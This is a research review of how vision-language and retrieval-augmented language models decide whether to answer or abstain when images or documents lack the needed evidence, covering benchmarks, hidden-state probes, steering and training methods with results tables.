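Classifiers that saw only the question or only the image were right about 48% of the time on the 300 test questions, no better than chance. A person checked 100 of the questions and confirmed the labels and explanations for 93 of them.

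Most of the unanswerable questions resemble the one about the lidded cups. In 52% of them, the thing asked about is too small or indistinct, such as the number on a distant, out-of-focus billboard. In 44% it is hidden, and a question can have more than one label. Only 9.5% ask about something that isn't in the photo at all.

### Asked to answer and asked to judge

He and Chen tested 11 models with two prompts. The first contained only the question, and the second added "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" and asked for a yes or no. The table shows how often the models declined or said "no" on unanswerable questions, and how often they attempted an answer or said "yes" on answerable ones.

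| Model | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: judged so | Answerable: attempted | Answerable: judged so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 100% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 100% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 96.7% | 100% | 86.0% |
| Average of 8 open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 100% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 97.4% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 96.7% | 38.4% |
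| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 100% | 90.1% |
| Average of 3 closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 98.0% | 68.4% |

The gap on unanswerable questions is very large, but part of it comes from a general shift towards "no". When asked to judge whether questions were answerable, Claude Haiku 4.5 also called 62% of the answerable ones unanswerable. GPT-5.4-mini is a better example of telling the two kinds apart, since it judged 89% to 90% of each correctly.

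When asked to judge whether a question could be answered, both models said "no" more often, but they also got better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The published rates imply that sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.8 to 1.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from about 1.2 to 2.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Under signal detection theory, d′ would have stayed the same if the second prompt had only lowered the threshold for saying that a question can't be answered.

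The benchmark's construction may exaggerate the gap. An unanswerable question was kept only if Qwen3.6-27B, asked to check it, agreed that the photo didn't contain the answer. This would have removed questions that are unanswerable in ways a model can't recognise. It is therefore unsurprising that the same model judged 96.7% of the remaining unanswerable questions correctly, and they may be easy for related models to judge too.

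The gap also varied with the subject of the question. Without a prompt to judge, Qwen3.6-27B declined 71% of the unanswerable questions about where things are but only 13% of those about how many there are. No untrained model declined more than 13% of the unanswerable counting questions.

### Reading a hidden state

At each layer, a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in this list by a weight, adds up the results and makes a prediction from the total. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labelled examples without changing the model. If the probe also predicts well on new examples, the hidden states contain information about the labels in an easily readable form.

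He and Chen used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins. They averaged these states over answerable training questions to get μ_A and over unanswerable ones to get μ_U. The line between the two averages gives a direction, and each new hidden state h gets a score for its position along it:

$$z(h) = \frac{(h - c)\cdot \hat d}{\sigma}, \qquad \hat d = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_U}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_U \rVert}$$

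Here c is the midpoint between the averages and σ is the spread of the scores in the training data. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, averaging (4, 2) for answerable questions and (1, −2) for unanswerable ones. The direction would be (0.6, 0.8) and the midpoint (2.5, 0). If the question about the cups produced the state (1, 0), its score would be −0.9 before dividing by σ, which is on the unanswerable side, but the model could still reply "tea".

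The usual measure of such scores is AUROC, the chance that a random answerable question scores higher than a random unanswerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On 326 questions not used to find the direction, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's hidden states reached 0.90 when the prompt was just the question, almost as high as the 0.92 when the prompt asked for a judgement, even though both used the direction found with the judging prompt. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 0.94 and 0.95, respectively.

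These models therefore hold information about answerability even while answering questions they should decline. This doesn't show that they know a question is unanswerable in the way a person would. The probe separates the two kinds of question using weights that researchers fitted to the correct labels, and the result doesn't show that the model itself uses that direction. The direction may also reflect something narrower, such as how small or blurred the relevant detail is, since this is the problem in half of the unanswerable questions.

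### Turning the signal into a choice

He and Chen then trained models to make the decision explicitly. With their method, Rep2Act, the model first produces the letter A for answerable or U for unanswerable, then a short explanation, then either an answer or a statement of what is missing. A small classifier estimates the probability of each letter from the model's hidden states. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the method averages this estimate with the model's own probabilities and inserts the letter with the higher average.

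Besides the standard loss, training includes a loss on the small classifier and two others. One requires a clear margin between the model's raw scores for the letters, v_A and v_U:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - s\,(v_A - v_U)\bigr)$$

The sign s is +1 for answerable questions and −1 for unanswerable ones. If U leads by 0.4 on an unanswerable question, the loss is 0.6, and it falls to zero when the lead reaches 1. The other loss penalises a model that assigns the right explanation and answer about the same probability after the wrong letter as after the right one. Models trained without this loss sometimes chose U and then answered the question anyway.

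The share of questions on which Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly chose whether to answer rose from 56.67% to 86.33%, and the 7-billion-parameter version's share rose from 59.33% to 88.67%. The next table compares Rep2Act with ordinary fine-tuning of the smaller model.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Right choice | Answerable: attempted | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 100% | 13.3% |
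| Fine-tuning, short replies | 63.0% | 98.0% | 28.0% |
| Fine-tuning, detailed replies | 77.7% | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| Rep2Act | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.0% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on replies that explain what is missing produced about 70% of the gain. Rep2Act further improved sensitivity from about 1.7 to 2.2, but it also declined 13% of the answerable questions. Scores on POPE and two general image-question tests fell by less than one point.

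The hidden-state classifier contributed little to the final choice. The trained 3-billion-parameter model classified 86.3% of questions correctly using only its probabilities for the two letters, and 87.3% with the classifier added. For the larger model, adding the classifier made no difference. The larger model's classifier ranked questions well, with an AUROC of 0.92, but its cut-off for declining was in the wrong place, so it was right only 63% of the time on its own.

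A more direct attempt to strengthen the signal also failed. He and Chen trained the model so that its score along the answerability direction matched the score it got when asked to judge answerability. This raised the share of right choices by only 0.66 points over similar training without this matching step. In the final layer, switching between the two prompts moved the average hidden state by about 10 units along the direction and 91 units in other directions. Asking for a judgement apparently changes much more than the strength of this signal, perhaps including which task the model is doing.

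The signal is much weaker outside VAD-R. With the trained 3-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.57 on *TUBench* and 0.58 on UNK-VQA, whose questions researchers made unanswerable by altering the photo or the wording. He and Chen report an F1 of 53.3% for detecting unanswerable questions under *TUBench*'s own prompts, slightly ahead of GPT-4o, but calling every question unanswerable would give an F1 of about 65%. The direction found on VAD-R is therefore unlikely to represent missing evidence in general.

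### Matched videos

Separate experiments give stronger evidence that some models can tell when evidence is missing. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) made 1,404 pairs of simulated physics tests for *TRAPSBench*. In half of the pairs, one video shows the outcome of an event and the other hides it behind a wall or stops before it. In the other half, both tests use the same video, but one asks an unanswerable question. They tested 16 models with an ordinary prompt and with one that told the models to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

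The extra instruction raised abstention on unanswerable items from 10% to 57% for a GPT-5 configuration and from 30% to 86% for a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, while false abstention stayed at or below 5% for both. Unlike Claude Haiku 4.5 on VAD-R, these models became more selective, perhaps because the prompt still asked them to answer whenever they could. Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller model, did less well, with false abstention rising from 3% to 26%.

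Probes that Pramono and colleagues trained on one kind of physics test also worked on others, with an AUROC of up to 0.91. Adding a direction associated with missing evidence to the hidden states of a single layer could make a model abstain or stop it from abstaining. This shows that the direction can influence the reply, which a probe alone can't establish. Directions from videos with a hidden outcome transferred to other settings, but those from videos of chaotic motion did not, and the two sets were almost unrelated. The models therefore seem to have several partly separate signals.

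In a sample of about 100 unsupported answers from a reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, 24% were stated confidently even though the model's written reasoning included doubts.

### Looking for mirages when the photo is present

Probes might also show when a model has a photo but answers without using it. To test this, Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each benchmark question four times. They counted a reply as mirage-like if the tested model gave the same answer in similar words without the photo, and as not mirage-like if, without the photo, it said it couldn't answer or expressed doubt. For some questions, one wording led to a mirage-like reply and another did not, even though the photo and the meaning were the same.

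Linear probes trained on these pairs classified new replies with 57% to 75% accuracy, depending on the benchmark and on whether the model was Ovis2.5-2B or Qwen3-VL-32B. A classifier that used only the words of the replies got 45% to 67%. The probes did better in each matching comparison, but sometimes only slightly. For Ovis on one medical benchmark, the probe got 68% and the word-only classifier got 67%, from a training set of 18 examples.

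Probes on the difference between the hidden states with and without the photo reached 71% to 97%. These scores are much less informative, because the labels also come from comparing the model with and without the photo. The researchers averaged hidden states over the words of the reply, so if the model refused to answer without the photo, the difference would reflect that refusal. A probe could learn to recognise refusals without detecting whether the model used the photo.

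To support their idea of a false image inside the model, Ben-Levi and colleagues note that the probes worked best on radiology questions whose wording gave few clues to the answer. But those questions also cover a narrower subject than the other benchmarks, which might make the replies easier to classify. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their main result as correlational.

### Steering a model towards abstention

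*Dr. No* changes hidden states directly, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that describes a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. For LLaVA-1.6, the dictionary has 32,768 features. The researchers compared features on altered questions that the model had correctly marked "Unanswerable" with those on ordinary questions it had answered correctly. They took the three features most associated with abstaining and the three most associated with answering, and changed the hidden states while the model read the prompt:

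$$h' = h + g\,\alpha\,(v_{\text{abstain}} - v_{\text{answer}})$$

Each v is the sum of three directions, and α sets the strength. The value of g, which is between 0 and 1, is higher when the features for abstaining are already active, so that the method interferes less with answerable questions.

On multiple-choice questions from UNK-VQA, accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 33.2% to 50.3%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, rose from 35.2% to 38.7%. Randomly chosen features raised it to only 35.6%, so the choice of features mattered. An instruction to abstain had a much cruder effect, raising accuracy on unanswerable questions to 93.8% but cutting it to 6.1% on answerable ones.

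However, a simpler change, adding a fixed amount to the model's score for the "Unanswerable" option, worked almost as well. It gave a harmonic mean of 38.0% at the best setting in the paper's full results and 36.3% at the weaker setting listed in the main comparison. Most of the benefit on this benchmark could therefore come from moving the threshold for abstaining.

In the examples used for the search, one feature almost perfectly separated the questions on which the model abstained from those it answered (AUROC 0.998). Because the examples were grouped by the model's response, the feature may largely reflect the option it was about to select.

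The effect of steering also depended on why a question was unanswerable. On the paired questions from *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, steering raised the share of pairs that the model got fully right from 53.4% to 57.6% when the question didn't fit the image. When the right option was missing, the model got 30.2% of pairs fully right with steering, well below the 41.3% achieved by rejecting its low-confidence answers. *Dr. No* concludes that no single signal controls abstention.

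### Declining because of an instruction

A model can also decline when the photo does contain the answer. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three models to be "safe and cautious" and to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. On POPE, abstention by Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 0% to 56%. It rose to 32% on VQAv2 and 28% on GQA, while LLaVA-1.6 abstained on only 3% to 13% of the questions. (The paper prints these rates as fractions labelled as percentages.)

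In one example, Qwen3-VL said that a bus was on the street but replied "Not visible" when told to be cautious. The photo hadn't changed, so the instruction caused the refusal, not a lack of evidence. Other cases are less clear. When asked where some animals live, the model changed its answer from "In the zoo" to "Not visible", which may be the better reply. When asked whether there was a car, it changed "No" to "Not visible". The keyword search counts that as an abstention, though it could just mean that no car is in view.

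To find out whether the models still used the photos, Gupta and Chakraborty measured how much a heavy blur changed the score of the first token in each reply. Blurring still changed the score when the models abstained, but in those cases the first token was part of the refusal, such as "Not" in "Not visible". The test therefore shows that the photo influenced the refusal, but not whether the model had the right answer available. As the title of *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) suggests, a model can rely on an image without having enough evidence to answer.

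Suppressing a direction associated with refusal provides a better test. Results for Qwen3-VL under the cautious instruction varied by dataset:

| Dataset | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 63% → 81% | 32% → 9% | 5% → 10% |
| GQA | 53% → 63% | 28% → 5% | 19% → 32% |
| POPE | 41% → 68% | 56% → 1% | 3% → 33% |

When the researchers suppressed refusal, the model correctly answered many of the VQAv2 questions it had declined. On POPE, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, about what guessing "yes" or "no" would produce. The model could therefore answer some of the questions it refused, but the paper's broader claim that refusal only withholds what the model sees does not hold for every refusal.

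When a prompt urges caution, a model may abstain because it was told to or because it judged the evidence insufficient, and the abstention rate can mix the two. Matched answerable questions help separate them, and checking the model's stated reasons would also help. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) keeps the unanswerable question the same and tracks how refusals and their stated reasons change with instructions and further training.

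### Whether training hides the signal

He and Chen hypothesize that models answer despite the internal signal because instruction tuning and preference training mostly reward answering, but none of their experiments tests this. A model that guesses could also be following the usual meaning of the question, since someone who asks for the number on a distant billboard may want a best guess.

A direct test would measure a model's answerability signal and how often it declines, both before and after visual instruction tuning. If the signal stayed as strong but the model declined less often, training would have weakened the link between the two. If the signal appeared only after tuning, image-anchored instructions would have helped create it. Ahmed and colleagues found that mirages increased after they trained a model only on correctly matched images, but this is compatible with either result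 because mirage rates describe only the model's replies.

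## Text models trained to answer from retrieved documents

In retrieval-grounded generation, the evidence is often missing in normal use because a search can easily return the wrong pages, whereas a photo usually goes missing only when something breaks. Researchers who work on text have therefore had to deal with missing evidence for years, and their results help show whether the pattern found with images is specific to images.

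### How a document reaches the model

Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system like those that companies use. It has four steps:

1. A program cuts the documents into short pieces, called chunks.
2. An embedding model turns the chunks and the user's question into vectors, and the system picks the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's.
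3. A second model rereads these chunks alongside the question and keeps the most relevant.
4. A language model receives the question and the remaining chunks and writes the answer.

An error in any of the first three steps can leave the language model without the evidence. In one case, the chunking cut off a sentence about a travel company's new online booking platform. When asked what platform the company had introduced, the model replied that this was not specified, which was correct for the text it had but left the user without the answer.

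The errors at the last step are quite similar to those made with images. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) uses a passage about American wildlife laws. The passage mentions a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales, then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and adds that these laws met little opposition. The table compares three mistakes about this passage with mistakes about the kitchen photo.

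| Failure | Question about the passage | Unsupported answer | Same failure with the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the evidence | When did the Bald Eagle Protection Act pass? | 1937 | "There is a toaster" |
| Adding to it | What did the treaty do? | It banned hunting two kinds of whale and was signed in London | "A kettle and two cups of tea" |
| Answering when it is silent | What was the treaty called? | The Bald Eagle Protection Act | "Tea", when asked what is in the cups |

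The treaty was called the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling and was signed in London. A model that gave either fact from memory would be right, but the passage would not support its answer.

If a clear photo of a counter shows no toaster, there is none in view, but a document can leave out an event that took place. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, one model that Leung and colleagues tested replied that the company had raised nothing. The retrieved text didn't support that answer, because it covered 2018 without mentioning fundraising at all.

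### Questions without answers

In SQuAD, a dataset from Stanford University, a model reads a paragraph and selects the words that answer a question. In the first version, every question had an answer in the paragraph, so the model always had to give one. Rajpurkar and colleagues argue that a model could therefore pick the words that seemed most related to the question, without checking whether the paragraph supported that answer.

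SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote about the same paragraphs as the answerable ones. Each question had to fit the paragraph's topic, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type, such as the name of a different law when the question asked for a law. Otherwise, a model could spot the unanswerable questions from their vocabulary alone.

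The models tested on SQuAD 2.0 estimated the probability that a question had no answer, and abstained when it passed a threshold. The best one had scored 85.8% on the original SQuAD, but scored 66.3% when trained and tested on SQuAD 2.0. People scored 89.5% on SQuAD 2.0, and a system that always abstained scored 48.9%. Training on examples of missing evidence was not enough to make these 2018 models good at recognising when evidence was missing.

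Program-generated unanswerable questions were much easier than the questions in SQuAD 2.0. The best score was 67.6% on the SQuAD 2.0 development questions, 83.0% when the researchers paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6% when they swapped names, numbers or adjectives by rule. Black rectangles and wrong images differ in difficulty in a similar way for vision-language models.

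The dataset also mixes questions about missing information with questions that have false premises. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 24 asked for something that the paragraph didn't address, such as who discovered a bacterium it mentioned, and so resemble the question about the lidded cups. Another 69 changed something in the paragraph, for example by inserting a negation, swapping a date or using an antonym. Many of these have false premises, like the negative instructions in LRV-Instruction. For example, one question asks "Which laws faced significant opposition?" when the passage says there was little. The remaining seven turned out to be answerable. A model gets full marks for "no answer" in every case and never has to say what is wrong with the question.

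Scores rose quickly, and Davis mentions a 2019 system that reached 83% after training on extra unanswerable questions written by another model. According to *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023), language models later outscored people on SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. But models trained on the dataset did poorly on other kinds of text, and unanswerable questions that arose naturally were still hard. These models were much weaker than today's, but the results suggest that they learned a narrower skill than their scores implied.

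### When a passage is enough

To study abstention in a retrieval system, researchers need to know which passages contain enough information to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, define a context as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. The answer need not be true, so researchers can label a context without knowing the right answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for a question about Ali's country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

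Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did the labelling, using a prompt to break the question into smaller ones, answer each from the context and then give a verdict. Its labels matched human labels in 93% of 115 test cases, compared with 81% for a simple check of whether the known answer appeared in the text.

By these labels, missing evidence is very common. On Musique, a standard set of questions that require combining several facts, 55% of the contexts were insufficient, even though the dataset supplies the passages.

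Joren and colleagues also tested five models on the 115 human-labelled cases, 52 of which had insufficient context.

| Model | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong answer | Insufficient: right answer | Sufficient: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 40.4% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 15.4% | 23.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 36.5% | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 19.2% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
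| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% | 3.2% |

When the context was insufficient to answer the question, the models answered wrongly in 15% to 40% of cases. If restraint means not going beyond the evidence, correct answers also count as failures, and the failure rate was 27% to 50%. The sample is small and the models date from 2024, but they declined far more often than most vision-language models do when the image is wrong.

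Right answers were more common on the larger datasets, where the strongest models got 35% to 62% of questions right with insufficient context. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, and in others the model supplied a missing fact from memory. Joren and colleagues do not treat this as a fault, since their ideal system answers whenever the context and the model's own knowledge together are enough.

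Models also answered more often when given documents. In one comparison, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without documents and only 18.6% with them. Some of this drop is appropriate, since many of the documents contained the answer, but Joren and colleagues suspect that any context makes a model more confident.

They then tried to train Mistral 7B, a small open model, to abstain, using 2,000 examples from each dataset. In one version, all the targets were ordinary answers. In another, they changed the target to "I don't know" for 400 examples with insufficient context.

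| Training | Musique: right / declined / wrong | HotpotQA: right / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% / 11.8% / 59.4% | 46.6% / 9.2% / 44.2% |
| Answers only | 31.4% / 0% / 68.6% | 43.4% / 0% / 56.6% |
| 400 changed to "I don't know" | 23.0% / 2.2% / 74.8% | 41.2% / 2.0% / 56.8% |

Training on answers alone eliminated abstention, much as training on correctly matched images did for Qwen2.5-VL. But training on examples of abstention barely restored it, and the model declined to answer less often than it had before any training.

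Two details of the set-up may explain this. Only 44% of the 2,000 HotpotQA training questions had sufficient context, so about 1,120 did not. The researchers changed 400 of those, which left about 720 that still taught the model to answer without enough evidence. They also chose which saved version of each model to test by its share of right answers, which favours versions that rarely decline to answer.

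### Trust-Align

In *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, a paper on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) take the stricter view that every claim should come from the documents. Their method, Trust-Align, treats a question as answerable if the documents support at least one claim in the reference answer.

The training data started with about 10,000 questions, each combined with different mixtures of relevant and irrelevant documents to make roughly 70,000 question-document pairs. For answerable pairs, GPT-4 wrote the preferred response by joining the supported claims and adding citations. For unanswerable pairs, the preferred response was a fixed apology saying that the search results did not contain the answer. The rejected responses were real mistakes by a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, including wrongly answering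 or refusing. The worst half of these mistakes yielded 19,000 preference pairs for direct preference optimisation.

Training on unanswerable questions made a large difference. On ASQA, a set of factual questions of which 64% were answerable, models trained without unanswerable questions answered everything. With them, Llama 2 7B answered 65% of the questions and Llama 3 8B answered 56%. Although these totals are close to 64%, the models still made many errors. The published scores imply that Llama 3 declined about 32% of the answerable questions and answered about 35% of the unanswerable ones.

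The table shows how training changed results on QAMPARI, whose questions have long lists of answers. The last column, d′, is calculated from the other two and measures how well each model separated answerable from unanswerable questions.

| Model and prompt | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary prompt | 13.9% | 35.6% | 0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, prompt that allows refusal | 91.9% | 97.9% | 0.6 |
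| Llama 3 8B with Trust-Align, same prompt | 50.2% | 89.1% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4, same prompt | 1.0% | 37.3% | 2.0 |

A prompt alone made the untrained model decline nearly every question, almost regardless of the documents. Trust-Align made the model more selective, but it still declined half of the questions it could have answered, and 65% of such questions on ELI5, which asks for long explanations.

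GPT-4 distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than the trained model did, but it answered far too often. On the paper's overall measure, which averages scores for choosing when to answer, correct claims and citations, GPT-4 scored 40.4 and the trained model 55.0. Changing GPT-4's threshold for declining might have helped it more than new training.

### Rewarding the choice to decline

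In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead used reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, and training favours those with higher rewards. They paired each question with passages from several search tools. In half of the examples, they ensured that the supporting passage was present. In the other half, they replaced it with other passages, so the context was still long and often on topic.

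The model must first choose between two formats. One quotes the supporting sentences and then answers. The other states that the evidence is insufficient, after which the model may still offer an answer from its own knowledge. The reward builds up in stages:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid format | 0 |
| Valid format, wrong choice about the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly marks the evidence as insufficient | 1.5 |
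| Correctly treats it as sufficient | 1.5 + R_c |

R_c depends on how closely the quoted evidence and the answer match the reference texts:

$$R_c = \alpha \cdot \text{overlap}(\text{evidence}) + \beta \cdot \text{overlap}(\text{answer})$$

The weights α and β set how much each part counts. An answer from memory earns nothing extra, so the model has no incentive to guess after it has marked the evidence as insufficient.

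The reward does lean slightly towards answering. Suppose the model thinks the passages are sufficient with probability p and expects a content score of c if they are. Treating them as sufficient then has an expected reward of 0.5 + p(1 + c), and marking them as insufficient has one of 0.5 + (1 − p). The first is higher when

$$p > \frac{1}{2 + c}$$

If c is 1, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model estimates more than a one-in-three chance that the passages suffice. A developer who considers unsupported answers worse than refusals would have to change the rewards.

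The next table shows how Alibaba's Qwen3-4B did after different kinds of training. HotpotQA is drawn from Wikipedia and QASPER from research papers. ARENA is another reinforcement learning method, whose reward does not cover missing evidence. "Flagged" means the model declined to answer or warned that the evidence was insufficient.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA, answerable: right | HotpotQA, unanswerable: flagged | QASPER, answerable: right | QASPER, unanswerable: flagged |
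|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5% | 60.8% | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| Trust-Align | 11.5% | 96.6% | 36.8% | 61.0% |
| Fine-tuning on GRACE's data | 84.1% | 44.1% | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% | 74.3% | 74.9% |

GRACE had the best balance on both datasets. On HotpotQA it improved only modestly on the untrained Qwen3-4B, which already did nearly as well when prompted with three worked examples, one of them a refusal. ARENA made the model flag missing evidence less often, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a reward given only for answering. Trust-Align again made the model decline far too often, although it had learned from different datasets.

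The paper's main scores do not separate false abstentions from wrong answers, but a chart in its error analysis does, averaged over several search tools. GRACE answered 91.6% of the answerable HotpotQA questions correctly, so it refused at most about 8% of them outright. The same limit for QASPER is about 26%. These limits may miss cases where the model gave the right answer with an unnecessary warning.

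The effect also depended on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B initially flagged 89% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions but got only 27% of the answerable ones right. GRACE raised accuracy on the answerable questions to 89% but cut the share of unanswerable questions flagged to 45%, so on this dataset it mainly taught an overcautious model to answer.

### When a model obeys completely

Some models decline to answer without extra training if the instruction is strict and the passages are plainly irrelevant. In *In RAG We Trust?*, Fasolino (2026) gave a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B three true but off-topic passages with each question and instructed it to answer only from the context, or else reply "Not enough information". It gave that reply in all 147 runs, which covered 37 questions. When it had no passages and was allowed to use its own knowledge, it answered correctly 83.7% of the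 time.

The two prompts differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but Llama evidently withheld many answers it could otherwise have given. Off-topic passages are an easy case, however, and this result doesn't show that Llama would detect when an on-topic passage lacks the answer. Vision-language models respond less reliably to such instructions. When told to abstain if necessary, Qwen2.5-VL also refused many questions even when the image it was given contained the answer.

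Whether a model should answer only from the retrieved documents depends on what the user is asking for. If a contract has no termination clause, a lawyer who asks about termination needs to be told so, rather than what contracts usually say. Similarly, a question about a patient's records calls for an answer from those records, because a plausible answer from the model's memory may not describe that patient. Restricting answers to the documents also lets a reader trace each claim to its source.

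But someone who asks which team a famous footballer played for just wants the answer, and a failed search shouldn't stop a model from giving it. Song, Sim and colleagues acknowledge that many applications are of this second kind. GRACE's format suits both kinds, since the model can report that the documents don't contain the answer and then offer one from memory. This still counts as evidential restraint if the warning is clear, because the model doesn't present its guess as supported by the documents.

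### When a document contradicts a photo

Some systems give a model both an image and retrieved text. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) tested four open vision-language models on 2,000 questions about photos, such as "What animal is shown in the image?" Each photo came with a caption that was either correct or had its key word changed, so a photo of a dog might come with a caption about a cat.

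The models answered 92.5% to 94.2% of the questions correctly when given correct text, but when the text was false, they replaced many of those correct answers with the text's claim. The table also shows how much weight each model gave the two sources.

| Model | Correct answers dropped for the false text | Weight on image, w_I | Weight on text, w_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 34.8% | 0.90 | 0.61 |
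| Qwen2-VL 7B | 47.9% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 62.3% | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| LLaVA-Interleave 0.5B | 71.4% | 0.59 | 0.78 |

Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped 34.1% on a subset of 500 questions.

The weights come from a comparison with an ideal observer, who treats the image and the text as independent evidence and adds up their log-odds. Basavaraj and Chandel measured each model's log-odds from the image alone, x_I, and from the text alone, x_T, then fitted

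$$y = w_I x_I + w_T x_T$$

where y is the log-odds when the model has both. The ideal observer has both weights equal to 1. Suppose the photo alone favours "dog" by 5 to 1 and the text alone favours "cat" by 4 to 1. The ideal observer would still favour "dog", by 5 to 4. With LLaVA-1.6's weights, "cat" would narrowly win, while with InternVL3's, "dog" would lead by about 1.8 to 1.

Basavaraj and Chandel's figures imply that LLaVA-1.6 got about 75% of the questions right from the photo alone, but only 32% with a false text. In many cases, then, the model could get the right answer from the photo but dropped it because of the text. Basavaraj and Chandel therefore go too far when they describe the dropped answers as not grounded in the image.

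The text did not always determine LLaVA-1.6's answer, either. The researchers paired examples so that one had a photo of a dog with a text about a cat, and the other had a photo of a cat with a text about a dog. The model followed the text both times in 41% of these pairs and the photo both times in 19%. In another 41%, it named the same thing both times, which suggests that it preferred that word whether it came from the photo or the text.

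The test cannot fully measure restraint because the prompt asked for a single word or phrase. That left no room for the best-supported reply, which would be that the photo shows a dog although the text mentions a cat. A simple way to approximate restraint is to discard any answer that changes when the text is removed. With false texts, LLaVA-1.6 would answer 39% of the questions and get 81% of those right. But when the text was correct and the photo badly blurred, the same check discarded half of the answers, nearly all of which were right.

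### Text and images compared

In both fields, training on supported answers seems to have a similar effect: it can improve a model's answers, but it does not teach the model when to decline. Llama 2 7B, trained with Trust-Align on answerable questions only, scored 77 for citations on ASQA, compared with 69 for an earlier citation-training method. However, it answered every question. The Mistral experiment is weaker support because wrong answers became more common and many of the training answers were not supported by the passages.

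For text, the evidence is more mixed on whether models need examples of missing evidence to learn to abstain. A prompt made Llama decline to answer when the passages were off-topic, and 400 examples of "I don't know" had almost no effect on Mistral. In Trust-Align and GRACE, such examples mostly made models more selective about when to abstain, which prompts alone did less reliably. TIDE also made Qwen2.5-VL more selective, with a similar increase in false abstention in some runs.

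The share of such examples may matter. They made up a fifth of the training data in the Mistral experiment, about half in GRACE and three quarters in TIDE. The three projects differ in too many other ways to attribute their results to the share alone. The Mistral experiment compared shares of zero and a fifth under the same settings, but did not test a larger one.

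## Whether the habit carries over to new tasks and to text

Most of the experiments so far tested models in the setting they were trained in, such as answering questions about images or about documents. If image-anchored instructions teach a general habit of answering from the evidence, models should also show that habit when the evidence is a passage of text or the task is new.

### Truthfulness after visual instruction tuning

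Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave an early, optimistic answer in *Sight Beyond Text*. They started with six language models of 3 or 7 billion parameters. Three, including LLaMA and LLaMA2, had learned only to continue text. The other three, including Vicuna and LLaMA2-chat, had also learned to follow instructions. They trained each model using LLaVA's two stages, with 80,000 image-anchored instructions in the second. They then removed the image encoder and the connector and tested the language model on text alone.

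The models were trained with full fine-tuning, which changes every weight in the language model, and with LoRA, a lighter method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

The main results come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In the version shown here, a model scores higher when it gives more probability to the true options. The last column shows the trained model's average score on the three POPE sets, with the image encoder attached.

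| Starting model | Training | TruthfulQA before | TruthfulQA after | POPE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | LoRA | 38.9% | 46.0% | 50.6% |
| LLaMA | Full | 34.1% | 35.8% | 61.1% |
| LLaMA2 | Full | 38.9% | 40.2% | 58.9% |
| LLaMA2-chat | LoRA | 44.6% | 44.6% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA2-chat | Full | 44.6% | 41.0% | 62.7% |
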